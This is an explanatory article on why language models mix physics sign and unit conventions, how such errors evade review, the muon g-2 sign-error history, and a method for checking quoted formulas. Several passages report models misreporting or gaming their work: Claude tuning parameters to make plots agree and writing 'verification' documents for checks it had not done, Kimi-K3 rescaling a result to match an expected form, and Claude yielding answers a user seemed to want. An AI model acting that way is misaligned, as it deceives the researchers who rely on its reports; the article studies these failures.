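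Convention errors probably cluster. A model that infers the wrong signature at the start may use it in every later formula, and GLM's early sign error spread through a series of linked problems. The 46% figure is therefore best read as an illustration of how small errors accumulate.

### Familiar formulas that override the prompt

A prompt can specify one convention while the model's training favours another, which researchers call a context-memory conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes two related kinds. In an inter-context conflict, documents in the prompt contradict each other, as two papers with different signatures might. In an intra-memory conflict, training has left the model with inconsistent answers, which may appear when someone rephrases a question.

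Studies of context-memory conflict disagree about whether models follow the prompt or their memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares earlier experiments and attributes much of the disagreement to the quality and amount of evidence in the prompt. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a name in a passage with another name, models still gave the remembered answer 47% of the time. When Xie and colleagues supplied fluent passages that supported the new answer, models followed the passage 96% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that models shown 50 to 100 passages gave the remembered answer less than 3.6% of the time. A one-line instruction to use (-,+,+,+) is weak evidence by comparison. It doesn't contain the formula the model needs, so the model has to recall or derive the right version.

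That extra step may introduce the error. *Task Matters* (2025) tested models on tasks that required different amounts of knowledge. Passages that contradicted a model's memory lowered performance on every type of task except those that required no knowledge. Copying a formula from the prompt should therefore be safer than recalling one and adapting it to a stated convention. The study also found that models relied more on memory when the contradicting passage was less plausible, so they may be less likely to follow an unusual convention because it looks like a mistake.

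The prompt can also have too much influence. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* describes an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-5.2 had to answer from memory while the prompt contained a plausible but conflicting passage. Its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7%. In a derivation, a paper in the prompt could similarly draw the model towards the paper's conventions when the user has asked for others.

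Disagreement in the training text may make a prompt less effective. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that new information in the prompt was least likely to alter models' answers about facts that change over time or that sources dispute. This pattern was more consistent than any effect of how well known a fact was. Formulas whose signs vary between textbooks resemble disputed facts, so instructions about conventions may work least well for the formulas that need them most. However, models may respond differently to a prompt that specifies a metric signature, which only chooses a convention, than to one that contradicts a fact, such as by saying Paris is in Japan.

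Experiments in physics are closer to the case of a recalled formula. In *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 72 physical mechanisms, mostly from atmospheric science, and wrote four versions of a problem for each. The familiar formula holds in one version and fails in another because a condition has changed. The other two keep the changed condition but add either the correct formula or a warning that the familiar one doesn't apply. For example, the warming effect of a small increase in carbon dioxide is roughly proportional to the increase. For a doubling, the relationship is logarithmic, so the proportional formula gives 5.35 watts per square metre instead of 3.71.

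Across 16 configurations of open models, accuracy was 13 to 57 percentage points lower when the familiar formula failed. Between 32% and 69% of the wrong answers were within 2% of the value the familiar formula gives, so the models were often applying that formula, not just making algebra slips. Adding the correct formula closed most of the gap, but the warning recovered only 0.7 to 8.4 points.

Even when a model recognized that a familiar formula was invalid, it sometimes gave the answer that formula produces. Ran and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Flash whether the familiar formula was valid for each problem. Among its wrong answers to problems where the formula was invalid, 53% matched the formula when the model had called it invalid, and 52% when the model had called it valid. Similarly, having a model state the right convention may do little to ensure that it uses the right formula.

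The errors in that study are formulas from the wrong system, not mixed-convention errors. A stated convention also gives a model more information than a bare warning, since the model can use it to derive the conversion. The strongest models have largely overcome the problem in short questions. On 46 related problems, every frontier model that could reason at length before answering scored 97% to 99%.

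Changing a unit or scale is closer to changing a convention. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (2026) gave eight models physical questions about images, along with a reference length, and then changed that length. All eight were most accurate at the original scale and adjusted their answers too little at others. For four of them, making the reference ten times larger typically changed the answer by a factor of only five. Two models gave the right relationship when asked for a ratio, but not when the answer had to be in metres.

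Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to work out the rules of worlds with invented physical laws from everyday observations and then make predictions. In one world, force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration. Gemini reverted to the usual law in four of its five attempts to infer the rules, but none of the three models' 45 numerical predictions combined the new law's direction with the old law's ratio.

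In another of Zhang's worlds, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second, and the rule applies to heat, rotation and orbits as well as ordinary motion. The models almost always predicted the right direction of change there, but often calculated the wrong ratio because they used standard relations instead. None of the 15 attempts passed. The models could therefore follow one simple replacement law, but not a rule that conflicted with many familiar formulas at once. An unusual metric signature is like the second rule because it changes formulas throughout a derivation.

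It's unclear what happens inside a model when it follows its memory instead of the prompt. Researchers have looked for attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, that favour one or the other. But *Memory vs. Context?* describes work by Li and colleagues in which heads swapped these roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. Suppressing a single head is therefore unlikely to fix the problem reliably.

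### Training on checkable answers

After training on text, developers often train models further on problems whose answers a program can check. Each problem needs a single correct answer, so someone has to specify the conventions. Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, did this for more than 2,500 problems written by other models. The model that wrote each problem also added the necessary conventions. Each answer was a short program whose output had to match a reference, usually to within a millionth.

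Some of these statements revealed the method, because a definition that fixes an answer's normalization may also show its form or the steps that lead to it. Woodward and colleagues noticed this only after training a 7-billion-parameter model. When they corrected the statements, accuracy on the validation problems fell from about 60% to 54%. They propose instead giving every model the same global list of conventions, both for writing problems and for solving them.

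A global list of conventions would remove the hints, but a model that always trains with the same list gets no practice at switching conventions, and the list could become a new default. Choosing at random from several complete lists would avoid this without giving hints about the solution. Neither approach has a published test.

Checking only the final answer also doesn't penalize some mixing of conventions. A derivation with two sign errors that cancel earns the same reward as a correct one. Woodward and colleagues include problems that ask for a ratio that doesn't depend on normalization, so a wrong normalization that affects both quantities equally doesn't change the score.

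Their results nevertheless suggest that this training reduces recall errors. They compared reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct answers, with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate a stronger model's solutions. For each method, another model labelled the major errors in failed attempts at the 20 problems on which performance had improved most.

| | Before training | After training |
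|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning: failed attempts | 1,378 | 480 |
| Factual errors per failed attempt | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Supervised fine-tuning: failed attempts | 1,499 | 493 |
| Factual errors per failed attempt | 0.51 | 0.44 |

With 100 attempts at each problem, reinforcement learning reduced factual errors from about 0.41 to 0.09 per attempt. The rates per failed attempt understate this reduction, because far fewer attempts failed. But these problems were chosen because they improved the most, so the effect would be smaller across the whole set.

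The "factual" label covers misread problems, contradictions of earlier results, and incorrectly recalled physics, while sign mistakes and missing factors count as mathematical errors. A mixed-convention error could get either label. One published example of a factual error is the claim that the matrix $\gamma^5$ squares to −1. With the usual definition, $\gamma^5=i\gamma^0\gamma^1\gamma^2\gamma^3$, it squares to +1, but leaving out the $i$ gives −1. The model may have gotten the fact wrong or reproduced it correctly from a source that uses the other definition. The label doesn't distinguish these cases, so a fall in factual errors doesn't show that mixed-convention errors have fallen.

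Ran and colleagues tested two models and found 19 combinations of model and mechanism for which the model never produced a correct answer before training. Reinforcement learning fixed only three of them. Worked examples helped more, as did guidance from a teacher model that had the correct formula. If a model almost never writes a formula in a rare convention, rewarding correct answers may therefore give it too few correct answers to learn from. When both conventions are common, the model can already write both versions and mainly has to learn when to use each.

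### Two rival explanations

A model might mix conventions simply because it loses track of one stated much earlier in the text. Menzo and colleagues argue that this is a separate source of error that grows with the length of the text, but they do not measure it. If they are right, a model trained only on sources that agree could still make the error when the prompt asks for a different convention.

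Ran and colleagues provide some evidence that extra material can make the right formula harder to find. On 17 of their mechanisms, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 23% without help, 54% with a handbook of 60 formulas that included the right one, and 97% with only the right formula. But the handbook added alternatives as well as length, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of length. The model may have found the right entry and rejected it, or chosen another that looked more familiar.

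A model's own earlier working can also mislead it. Woodward and colleagues found that a strong model couldn't reliably locate errors in solutions longer than 10,000 tokens, because it often flagged steps that the solution had already abandoned. Similarly, if a model tries one convention in a long derivation and then switches to another, formulas in both conventions remain in the text it is continuing.

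The other competing explanation is pressure to match an expected answer. Claude adjusted parameters to make plots agree in Schwartz's project, and Kimi-K3 multiplied a correct result by $e$ to give the charge its usual form. In both cases the model may have changed its work to fit a target, which doesn't require confusion about conventions. Rewarding only final answers could strengthen this habit. But the model doesn't see the reference answer during training, so it can aim only at an answer it remembers or considers likely. This explanation is therefore hard to distinguish from a familiar formula overriding the prompt.

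### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a model the same derivations under different conditions. Each derivation would need several quoted formulas and have a known answer in two conventions, one common and one rare. The prompt would specify one convention or neither. The researchers would also vary how much neutral text comes between this statement and the point where the model needs the formula. They would show the model an expected answer in the specified convention, an expected answer in the other convention, or no expected answer.

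*That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of conflicts in code generation, provides a way to score the results. It first tests the model without context to find its remembered answer, then adds conflicting context and classifies the new answer as matching the memory, the context or neither. Applying this method to each quoted formula would separate reversion to a default convention from ordinary algebra mistakes.

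| Explanation | What should increase the errors | Which version the model should use |
|---|---|---|
| Competing versions | No convention in the prompt | Either, with changes during the derivation |
| Familiar formula overrides the prompt | A rare convention in the prompt | The common one |
| Information lost in a long context | More text after the statement | The common one, or a mixture |
| Pressure to match an answer | An expected answer from the other convention | The one that gives the expected answer |

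A model could use the common version of a formula when the prompt specifies the rare one, either because the common version is more familiar or because the model has lost track of the specification. Repeating the specification just before the formula would distinguish these causes. If the errors disappear, the model had probably lost track of the specification. If they remain, the model is following the familiar formula over an instruction it has just received.

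The experiment would have to be large, because strong models make few errors. Detecting a drop in the error rate from 2% to 1% would take about 2,300 quoted formulas in each condition, even if the errors were independent. If errors cluster within derivations, the number would be higher, so many short derivations would be more informative than a few long ones.

Changing the prompt can't show whether disagreement in the training text is the original cause. To test that, researchers would need to train small models from scratch, as Krestnikov did, on sets of derivations that differ only in their use of conventions. One set would use a single convention, another would use two and state at the start of each derivation which one it follows, and a third would use the same two without stating which. If undeclared disagreement encourages mixing, models trained on the third set should mix conventions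 within a derivation more often than those trained on the second, even when both receive the same opening lines.

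## Why these errors pass review

A reviewer usually follows the algebra in a derivation, compares the quoted formulas with their sources and checks the units. If a model wrote the derivation, the reviewer may also ask a second model to look for mistakes. A mixed-convention error can pass all four checks because none of them tests whether the quoted formulas use the same conventions.

### Algebra, citations and units

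For example, a model might quote the Standard Model's photon dipole coefficient as −0.30 from a paper on quark decays, then use Peskin and Schroeder's rules to calculate a new particle's contribution as +0.03. It would conclude that the particle lowers the decay rate to 0.81 times the Standard Model's, when the particle actually raises it to 1.21 times.

A reviewer who checks the algebra will add the two numbers, square the total, divide by $0.30^2$ and also get 0.81. This check shows only that the result follows from the inputs, and no single set of conventions makes both inputs true.

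Comparing the derivation with the cited paper doesn't reveal the error either, because the paper does give −0.30. A reviewer who insisted on an exact match would accept this derivation and reject one that correctly converted the value to +0.30.

Checking units can't reveal the error because the wrong factor is a pure number. If a quantity has the form $k\,x^ay^b$, its units restrict the powers $a$ and $b$ but not $k$, which contains the sign and any factors of 2 or π. Even with ħ and $c$ written out, electric charge has the same units in the Gaussian and Heaviside–Lorentz systems, so a misplaced 4π passes. Setting ħ = c = 1 weakens the check further because charge becomes a pure number, so a formula with $e$ in place of $e^2$ still has the right units.

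The answer may not look suspicious either. A new particle could plausibly lower the decay rate by 19% or raise it by 21%, so a physicist would have no immediate reason to prefer one result over the other.

### Reviewers who miss the same errors

A second reviewer helps most if they miss different errors from the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given error is $0.2\times0.2$, or 4%. But if they miss the same errors, 20% still get through, and the second reviewer adds nothing. More generally, both miss a fraction $0.2q$ of errors, where $q$ is the chance that the second reviewer misses an error that the first missed. If $q$ is 60%, 12% of errors get past both.

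Adding more model reviewers doesn't solve the problem if they all miss some of the same errors. Suppose 10% of errors involve a convention so familiar that every model misses the mismatch, and each model independently misses 11% of the rest. Each model alone then misses about 20% of all errors. Two models together miss 11.1%, three miss 10.1%, and adding more models can't bring the rate below 10%.

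Comparing the reviewers' lists of errors wouldn't reveal this. Out of 100 errors, two such models would each find 80, with 71 in common. The usual estimate of the total assumes that the models find errors independently, and gives $80\times80/71\approx90$. Together they would have found 89, so it would look as if only one error were left when there are 11.

Models from different companies probably share many defaults, since they learn from many of the same textbooks and papers. Liu and colleagues' results by topic suggest that strong models fail on the same problems. The twelve models that scored above 95% gave 20 wrong answers in total. Fifteen of these were on the 13 problems about quantum electrodynamics and renormalization, compared with the three or four expected if errors were spread evenly.

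Nine of the twelve models, from four companies, got exactly one of the six renormalization problems wrong, and none got two wrong. If the nine errors had fallen at random among the six problems, the chance that no model would have two would be about 3%. So a single problem probably caused most of these errors. If it caused all nine, then for any model that got it wrong, 8 of the other 11 did too, so $q$ for that problem would be 73%.

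This evidence is indirect. The results don't identify the problem, and the models may have failed because it was hard or because the reference answer was wrong, rather than because they shared a convention. Solving a problem also differs from reviewing someone else's solution, and a model might notice a mistake in another model's work that it would have made itself.

Models sometimes make the same mistakes in research problems too. Three models calculated lengths instead of areas in the black-hole problem that Chandra and colleagues posed, and the three models that Schwartz used all missed some of the same terms. But Schwartz also found that GPT and Claude caught each other's errors, so each can notice some errors that the other misses.

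Liu and colleagues provide a more direct test of models as reviewers. They compared the three physicists' decisions on 60 responses with those of GPT-5.6 as well as Opus 5:

| Question | Claude Opus 5 agreed with the physicists | GPT-5.6 agreed with the physicists |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 98% | 92% |
| Does the derivation support the answer? | 73% | 67% |

The judges had a reference answer for the first question, so they could often decide by comparing two formulas. The second question is closer to reviewing a derivation. The instructions told the judges to look for pairs of sign errors that cancel and for signs changed without justification to match a known result. One judge disagreed with the physicists on 27% of these decisions and the other on 33%. If those disagreements were independent, both judges would be wrong about 9% of the time, but the overlap could be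 as high as 27%. Liu and colleagues don't report it. The judges also had a complete reference solution for both questions, which nobody has for a new research calculation.

A model may also report a check it hasn't done. When Schwartz asked Claude to confirm that its formulas agreed with simpler calculations, Claude wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that weren't in the paper. He had to ask whether it had honestly checked everything. Adding a second reviewer that reports checks it hasn't done doesn't reduce the number of missed errors.

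### The muon's magnetic moment

Physicists relied on similar checks in the muon calculation, and a wrong sign survived for six years. It affected the contribution from hadronic light-by-light scattering, in which photons near the muon scatter off one another by briefly turning into hadrons (particles made of quarks). Experiments hadn't measured this process fully enough to give the contribution's size, so theorists had to calculate it.

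The largest part comes from a neutral pion that connects to two photons at each end. The pion's field changes sign in a mirror image, so each end contributes a Levi-Civita tensor, and the calculation multiplies the two tensors together. Several groups calculated the result before 2002:

| Calculation | Sign of the pion term | Cause of any sign error |
|---|---|---|
| Kinoshita and two colleagues, 1985 | Positive | Two errors that cancelled |
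| Hayakawa and Kinoshita, with Sanda, from 1995 | Negative | FORM's rule for the tensors |
| Bijnens, Pallante and Prades, from 1995 | Negative | A factor with the wrong sign in two computations |
| Bartoš and colleagues, 2001 | Negative | Not explained in the other groups' corrections |
| Knecht and Nyffeler, 2001 | Positive | None |

As a precaution, Bijnens and his two colleagues calculated the pion term twice, independently, and compared the results. Both calculations had the correct sign on paper, but the physicists made the same sign mistake in an overall factor when they entered each one into the integration program. The two answers agreed with each other and with earlier published results, so the group saw no reason to doubt them.

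Agreement between two calculations is weaker evidence for a sign than for a number. Two people who both get a sign wrong will always agree, but unrelated numerical mistakes rarely give the same wrong number. Published results can make this worse, because a group is more likely to look for a mistake when its answer disagrees with the literature.

The group's other tests couldn't settle the overall sign. Bijnens and another colleague had varied the function that describes how the pion couples to photons and found no major problem, but this mainly tested the size of the result.

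Other physicists couldn't easily find the errors from the published papers. In *Hadronic light-by-light corrections to the muon g-2*, Knecht and Nyffeler write that both groups had already changed their totals, and even the signs, for reasons that were hard to follow. Part of the difficulty was that both calculations quickly became numerical. Knecht and Nyffeler found a missing minus sign in a formula published by Bijnens and his colleagues, who later confirmed the misprint but said it hadn't caused the wrong result. Knecht and Nyffeler found no similar discrepancy in Hayakawa and Kinoshita's papers, and couldn't make a more detailed comparison without the intermediate formulas.

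One apparent warning was that a simpler calculation, which replaces the hadrons with a loop of quarks, gives a positive result. Some physicists argued that the full answer must therefore be positive. In a conference talk on the calculation, Nyffeler (2002) rejects this argument because the quark loop doesn't correctly reproduce the behaviour of the dominant contribution. Bijnens and his colleagues had also compared their result with the quark loop at high energies, and found good numerical agreement after including another contribution, even though the pion term and the quark loop had opposite signs. The argument from the quark loop gave the correct sign, but it wasn't sound enough to show that the published sign was wrong.

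Knecht and Nyffeler did more of the calculation by algebra than the earlier groups. This reduced the main part of the pion term to integrals in which the important functions were positive, so they could see the sign before computing a number. They also tested a known limit. If the pion's coupling to photons is constant, the answer grows as $\mathcal C\ln^2\Lambda$, where Λ is the highest energy included. Together with two colleagues, in *Hadronic light-by-light scattering contribution to the muon g-2*, they derived the coefficient by a largely separate method:

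$$\mathcal C=3\left(\frac{N}{12\pi}\right)^2\left(\frac{m_\mu}{F_\pi}\right)^2\approx0.025 ,$$

where $N=3$ is the number of colours. Their numerical results gave the same positive value. Physics Today's *Correction* (2002) credits them and their colleagues with being the first to make a convincing case that the accepted sign was wrong.

To find out which group had made the mistake, Hayakawa and Kinoshita first repeated their own calculation and again got a negative result. When they put Knecht and Nyffeler's final formulas into their own integration program, they got a positive result of the same size. This showed that the integration was correct and that the disagreement came from an earlier step. They then repeated Knecht and Nyffeler's algebra in FORM and got the opposite sign to the published one, whichever group's formula they used to extract the magnetic moment.

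One remaining difference was that Knecht and Nyffeler had used a program called REDUCE instead of FORM. Hayakawa and Kinoshita therefore tested both programs on the product of two Levi-Civita tensors. REDUCE gave the correct −24, but FORM gave +24 even after they had entered the metric signature.

Physics Today's *Correcting a correction weakens a whiff of supersymmetry* traces this rule to a Dutch tradition of multiplying the tensor by $i$. FORM descends from Schoonschip, a program that the Dutch physicist Martinus Veltman began in the 1960s. Kinoshita and others had used FORM successfully for pure quantum electrodynamics calculations, but the extra $i$ caused no problems there, so their success was not evidence that they were handling the tensors correctly.

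The 1985 calculation contained two sign errors that cancelled, leaving the final sign correct. The 1995 calculation corrected only one of them, which made the final sign wrong. A reviewer who confirmed that correction would have been right about that step, even though the result was now wrong.

Correcting both signs raised Hayakawa and Kinoshita's total for hadronic light-by-light scattering from about $-79\times10^{-11}$ to $+90\times10^{-11}$, a change of 11 times their stated uncertainty. The total from Bijnens and his colleagues rose from $-92\times10^{-11}$ to $+83\times10^{-11}$, a change of more than five times their stated uncertainty.

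Knecht and Nyffeler put the remaining gap between the measured magnetic moment and the Standard Model's prediction at about 250 ± 160 in the same units. The original gap of 2.6 standard deviations would have been roughly 420. Physics World's *Uncertainty over muon result* (2001) puts the chance that the original gap was a statistical fluke at 1%. After the correction, which did not change the measurement, Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Update on the g-2 Experiment* puts the chance at 13% and no longer describes the gap as a significant sign of new physics.

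Later calculations confirmed the positive sign. Blokland, Czarnecki and Melnikov derived an algebraic formula for the pion term in *Pion pole contribution to hadronic light-by-light scattering and muon anomalous magnetic moment*. The formula's value agreed with Knecht and Nyffeler's when both used the same model of the pion. Knecht and Nyffeler had estimated the contribution from the pion and two similar particles at $(83\pm12)\times10^{-11}$. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) calculate $(84.3\pm0.8)\times10^{-11}$ in *Neutral Pseudoscalar Mesons, Hadron Light-by-Light Scattering, and the Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*. They think physicists still don't know the size of the contribution to better than 5%.

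Repeating a calculation can reveal errors when the second version uses a different method. Kinoshita and Nio (2002), in *Revised α^4 term of lepton g-2 from the Feynman diagrams*, recalculated 18 diagrams by a method independent of the original. Comparing the two results revealed a programming error in the first version, although its effect was too small to matter for the muon's comparison with experiment.

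### Rejecting a correct answer

In November 2001, a reviewer who compared Knecht and Nyffeler's result with the recent literature would have found three groups that disagreed with them about the sign. Rejecting the paper for that reason would have meant rejecting a correct result. A checker can make the same mistake by rejecting a correct answer because its convention differs from the reference's.

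Automated graders make this mistake if they only test whether two formulas are algebraically equal. Liu and colleagues first used a program to compare each answer with the reference, then sent answers that it couldn't confirm to a model judge. The judge accepted many of them:

| Model | Answers confirmed by the program | Answers finally counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.0% | 100% |
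| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.3% | 98.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 77.3% | 92.0% |

If Liu and colleagues had relied on the program alone, they would have missed 24 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 75 correct answers and ranked it below Qwen 3.5, which actually got six problems wrong. Not all of these cases involve conventions. Liu and colleagues mention conventions as one reason equivalent answers can be hard to match, but a program may also fail to simplify a formula or read its notation. They don't report how many answers each cause affected.

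Using such a program to train a model could do more damage. The model would get no reward for about a third of its correct answers, and it could improve its score by learning the form of the reference answers. If those answers all followed the same conventions, training would strengthen the model's tendency to use them by default, and it might later use them where they don't apply.

Whether a rejection is a false alarm depends on what the problem specified. Kimi-K3's rescaled charge would have been acceptable if the problem had left the normalization open. A checker therefore needs to know which conventions the problem left open, which a reference answer alone doesn't show.

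False alarms also take time to investigate. Suppose a derivation has 50 quoted formulas, and a model mishandles the conventions of 1% of them. A checker that catches 80% of the errors but wrongly flags 5% of the correct formulas would raise an average of 0.4 real alarms and 2.5 false ones per derivation, so about one alarm in seven would be real. If each alarm took an hour to investigate, finding one error would take about seven hours.

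The proportion of false alarms rises as models improve. If the model mishandled only 0.1% of formulas, the same checker would raise about 63 alarms for every real error. Reviewers might then start ignoring alarms, including those that flag real errors.

Using two checkers creates a trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. With the same rates and independent mistakes, there are two simple ways to combine them:

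| Rule | Errors missed | Correct formulas flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 20% | 5% |
| Flag a formula if either checker objects | 4% | 9.75% |
| Flag a formula only if both object | 36% | 0.25% |

If the checkers share defaults, both rules work less well. The checkers may overlook the same mismatches and object to the same correct formulas in unfamiliar conventions. Requiring both checkers to object would then remove fewer false alarms than the table suggests.

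Repeatedly asking a model to look for mistakes may also lead it to report ones that aren't there. Schwartz recommends repeating the request until the model finds nothing new, because Claude often stopped after finding one error. But he also found that under pressure Claude would eventually give the answer he seemed to want, even without justification. He doesn't say how often this happened.

A false alarm does the most harm when a reviewer acts on it, because the change can introduce a mixed-convention error into a correct derivation. In the photon dipole example, a derivation that correctly converted −0.30 to +0.30 no longer matches the cited paper. If a reviewer mistakes the difference for a copying error and restores the minus sign, the predicted rate changes from 1.21 to 0.81 times the Standard Model's.

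## How to check the conventions of a quoted formula

If a derivation contains +0.30 and the paper it cites contains −0.30, a reviewer can't tell a deliberate conversion from a copying error unless someone has written down the conventions of both. A *convention record* is a written list of the conventions of a derivation and of each quoted input in it. A person or a model can build one and use it in six steps:

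1. List every quoted input, including numbers from tables, formulas recalled from memory and rules built into software.
2. Find where the source defines each symbol in the input.
3. Enter the source's choices and the derivation's choices side by side in the convention record.
4. If any of them differ, derive the conversion rule from a quantity that has the same value in both conventions.
5. Translate the input, and keep both versions in the record.
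6. Test the translated input against a known limit before using it.

The list should include software rules because they can cause errors like the one in the muon calculation. Hayakawa and Kinoshita could have prevented that error by testing FORM on one identity before they began.

The record should also identify the version of each source, because the same numbered equation can have different signs in different versions. The published version of *Two-component spinor techniques and Feynman rules for quantum field theory and supersymmetry* uses the signature (+,-,-,-), but one of its three authors keeps an otherwise identical version online that uses (-,+,+,+). A single macro in the source file sets the signature.

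Some conventions can be interpreted only when the record lists them together. *Aspects of astrophysical particle production and beyond the Standard Model phenomenology* (2019) lists which quantities usually change sign with the metric signature. The photon field $A_\mu$ does, but the covariant derivative $D_\mu$ and the ordinary derivative $\partial_\mu$ don't. So $\partial_\mu+ieA_\mu$ under (+,-,-,-) becomes $\partial_\mu-ieA_\mu$ under (-,+,+,+). Two papers that differ in both the signature and this sign may agree completely, and a checker who compares only the covariant derivatives would wrongly report a conflict.

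### A worked example: light scattering off an electron

When low-energy light scatters off a free electron, the Thomson cross-section gives the electron's effective area as a target. Suppose a field-theory calculation uses Heaviside–Lorentz units with ħ = c = 1, so that $e^2=4\pi\alpha$. It quotes the cross-section from a text in Gaussian units:

$$\sigma=\frac{8\pi}{3}\,\frac{e^4}{m^2},$$

where $m$ is the electron's mass. *Kinetic Theory of Cosmological Magnetogenesis at Second Order* (2026), a paper on the origin of cosmic magnetic fields, has this formula with the factors of $c$ written out. The formula is correct there, because $e^2=\alpha$ in Gaussian units. Putting $e^2=4\pi\alpha$ into it gives

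$$\sigma=\frac{8\pi}{3}\,\frac{(4\pi\alpha)^2}{m^2}=(4\pi)^2\,\frac{8\pi\alpha^2}{3m^2}\approx158\times0.665\text{ barns}\approx105\text{ barns}.$$

A barn is $10^{-24}$ cm², and the correct answer is 0.665 barns. The convention record for this input would look like this:

| Entry | Derivation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Electric charge | $e^2=4\pi\alpha$, so $e\approx0.303$ | $e^2=\alpha$, so $e\approx0.085$ |
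| Evidence for that choice | Stated at the start | Value of the electron radius beside the formula |
| ħ and $c$ | Both set to 1 | $c$ written out |
| Sign of $e$ | No effect, since only $e^4$ appears | No effect |
| Cross-section | $e^4/6\pi m^2$, after conversion | $8\pi e^4/3m^2c^4$ |

The first row exposes the mismatch before anyone calculates a number. Since α is the same in both systems, the source's $e^2$ equals the derivation's $e^2/4\pi$. Making that substitution in the quoted formula gives

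$$\sigma=\frac{8\pi}{3}\left(\frac{e^2}{4\pi}\right)^2\frac1{m^2}=\frac{e^4}{6\pi m^2},$$

which is 0.665 barns.

The final test would have revealed the error even if the checker had wrongly assumed that both texts use the same units. The Particle Data Group (2026) lists the cross-section as 0.66524587051(62) barns in its table of physical constants. The wrong answer is 158 times larger, or about $(4\pi)^2$, which suggests an error in the units of charge because the formula contains two factors of $e^2$. The listed value is calculated from the electron's radius with the same theoretical formula, so this comparison tests the conversion but not the theory of scattering.

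The checker should make this comparison before using the cross-section in another calculation. Astronomers use the cross-section to calculate the luminosity at which the pressure of a star's light overcomes its gravity. For a star with the Sun's mass, this limit is about 33,000 times the Sun's luminosity, but a cross-section of 105 barns lowers it to about 210 times. The Sun is still well below that, so testing the result on the Sun would not expose the error. The error would be clear for a star of 20 solar masses, because the calculated limit would be about 4,200 times the Sun's luminosity and such stars are roughly ten times brighter than that.

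The reference value needs checking too. *Corrections to Laser Electron Thomson Scattering* (2013) gives the cross-section as both $6.6\times10^{-24}$ cm² and 0.66 barns, which differ by a factor of ten. The value in barns is correct. Dividing 105 barns by the incorrect value gives about 16, which is close enough to 4π that someone could wrongly conclude that only one factor of $e^2$ needs converting.

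Quoting the formula in terms of α avoids the problem. *Feynman Diagrams for Beginners* (2016) writes it as $8\pi\alpha^2/3m_e^2$, which is the same in Gaussian and Heaviside–Lorentz units. It then restores ħ and $c$ by requiring the result to be an area, which gives a factor of $\hbar^2/c^2$. This method determines the powers of ħ and $c$ uniquely, but it can't restore a missing 4π.

### When the source doesn't state its conventions

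Even when a source states its conventions, the statement may be hard to find. *Lecture Notes in Cosmology* (2018) mentions Gaussian units in an appendix, partway through a derivation of Thomson scattering. It adds that a force then has the dimensions of $e^2/r^2$. This is also true in Heaviside–Lorentz units, where the force between two electrons is $e^2/4\pi r^2$, so only the word "Gaussian" identifies the units.

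If a checker finds no statement, another formula in the same source may show which convention it uses. Any of these would identify the units of charge:

| Quantity | Gaussian | Heaviside–Lorentz |
|---|---|---|
| Power radiated by a charge with acceleration $a$ | $2e^2a^2/3c^3$ | $e^2a^2/6\pi c^3$ |
| Energy flux of a light wave with electric field $E$ | $cE^2/4\pi$ | $cE^2$ |
| Classical electron radius | $e^2/mc^2$ | $e^2/4\pi mc^2$ |

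*Radiative Processes in High Energy Astrophysics* (2012) gives the power and the radius in Gaussian form, while *Corrections to Laser Electron Thomson Scattering* gives them in Heaviside–Lorentz form. A numerical value can also identify the unit system. The paper on magnetic fields gives the electron radius as $e^2/m_ec^2=2.82\times10^{-13}$ cm. In Heaviside–Lorentz units, where $e^2=4\pi\alpha$, the same expression would give $35\times10^{-13}$ cm, so the paper must use Gaussian units. The formula for the electron's acceleration, $a=eE/m$, does not help because it is the same in both systems.

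Signs can be inferred in a similar way. Romão and Silva need only three printed Feynman rules to find the electroweak signs that matter. Besides the photon's coupling, they use the W boson's coupling to a fermion, which gives the sign of the weak term, and then the Z boson's coupling, which gives the sign of the Z field.

Checking the inferred convention against another formula from the source can reveal a misprint in the first. Romão and Silva compared their rules with six works that print the complete set, and found at least one disagreement in three of them. Most of the disagreements were in the overall signs of individual rules, so anyone who inferred a convention from one of those rules alone could have got it wrong.

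The other option is to derive the input again. For the Thomson cross-section in Heaviside–Lorentz units, a light wave accelerates the electron by $a=eE/m$, so the electron radiates a power of

$$\frac{e^2a^2}{6\pi c^3}=\frac{e^4E^2}{6\pi m^2c^3}.$$

Dividing by the wave's energy flux, $cE^2$, gives $e^4/6\pi m^2c^4$. This two-line derivation still uses two quoted formulas. Taking the power from a Gaussian text and the flux from a Heaviside–Lorentz one would give $2e^4/3m^2c^4$. With $e^2=4\pi\alpha$, that is 8.4 barns, too large by a factor of $4\pi$ instead of $(4\pi)^2$.

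When an input is too hard to derive again and its source gives no clues about the convention, the checker should mark the convention as unknown and calculate the final result with each possible choice. The choice matters only if the results differ, in which case the derivation can't support a definite answer until someone settles the convention.

### Which physical tests detect which mismatches

The last step can use other physical requirements besides known limits. Each one detects some mismatches and misses others:

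| Test | Can detect | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Energy is positive | A metric sign copied into an energy formula | Wrong positive factors, such as 4π or √2 |
| Gauge invariance | A covariant derivative and field strength from different books; generators normalized differently for quarks and gluons | A factor that multiplies every term; the sign of a photon dipole coefficient |
| Conservation of probability | An amplitude and a rate formula with different normalizations | A wrong relative sign used throughout |
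| Independence of the renormalization scale | A mass or coupling taken at the wrong scale | MS values in an MS-bar formula; fixed signs and factors |
| Known limits | Any mismatch that changes the limit | Any mismatch that cancels in the limit |

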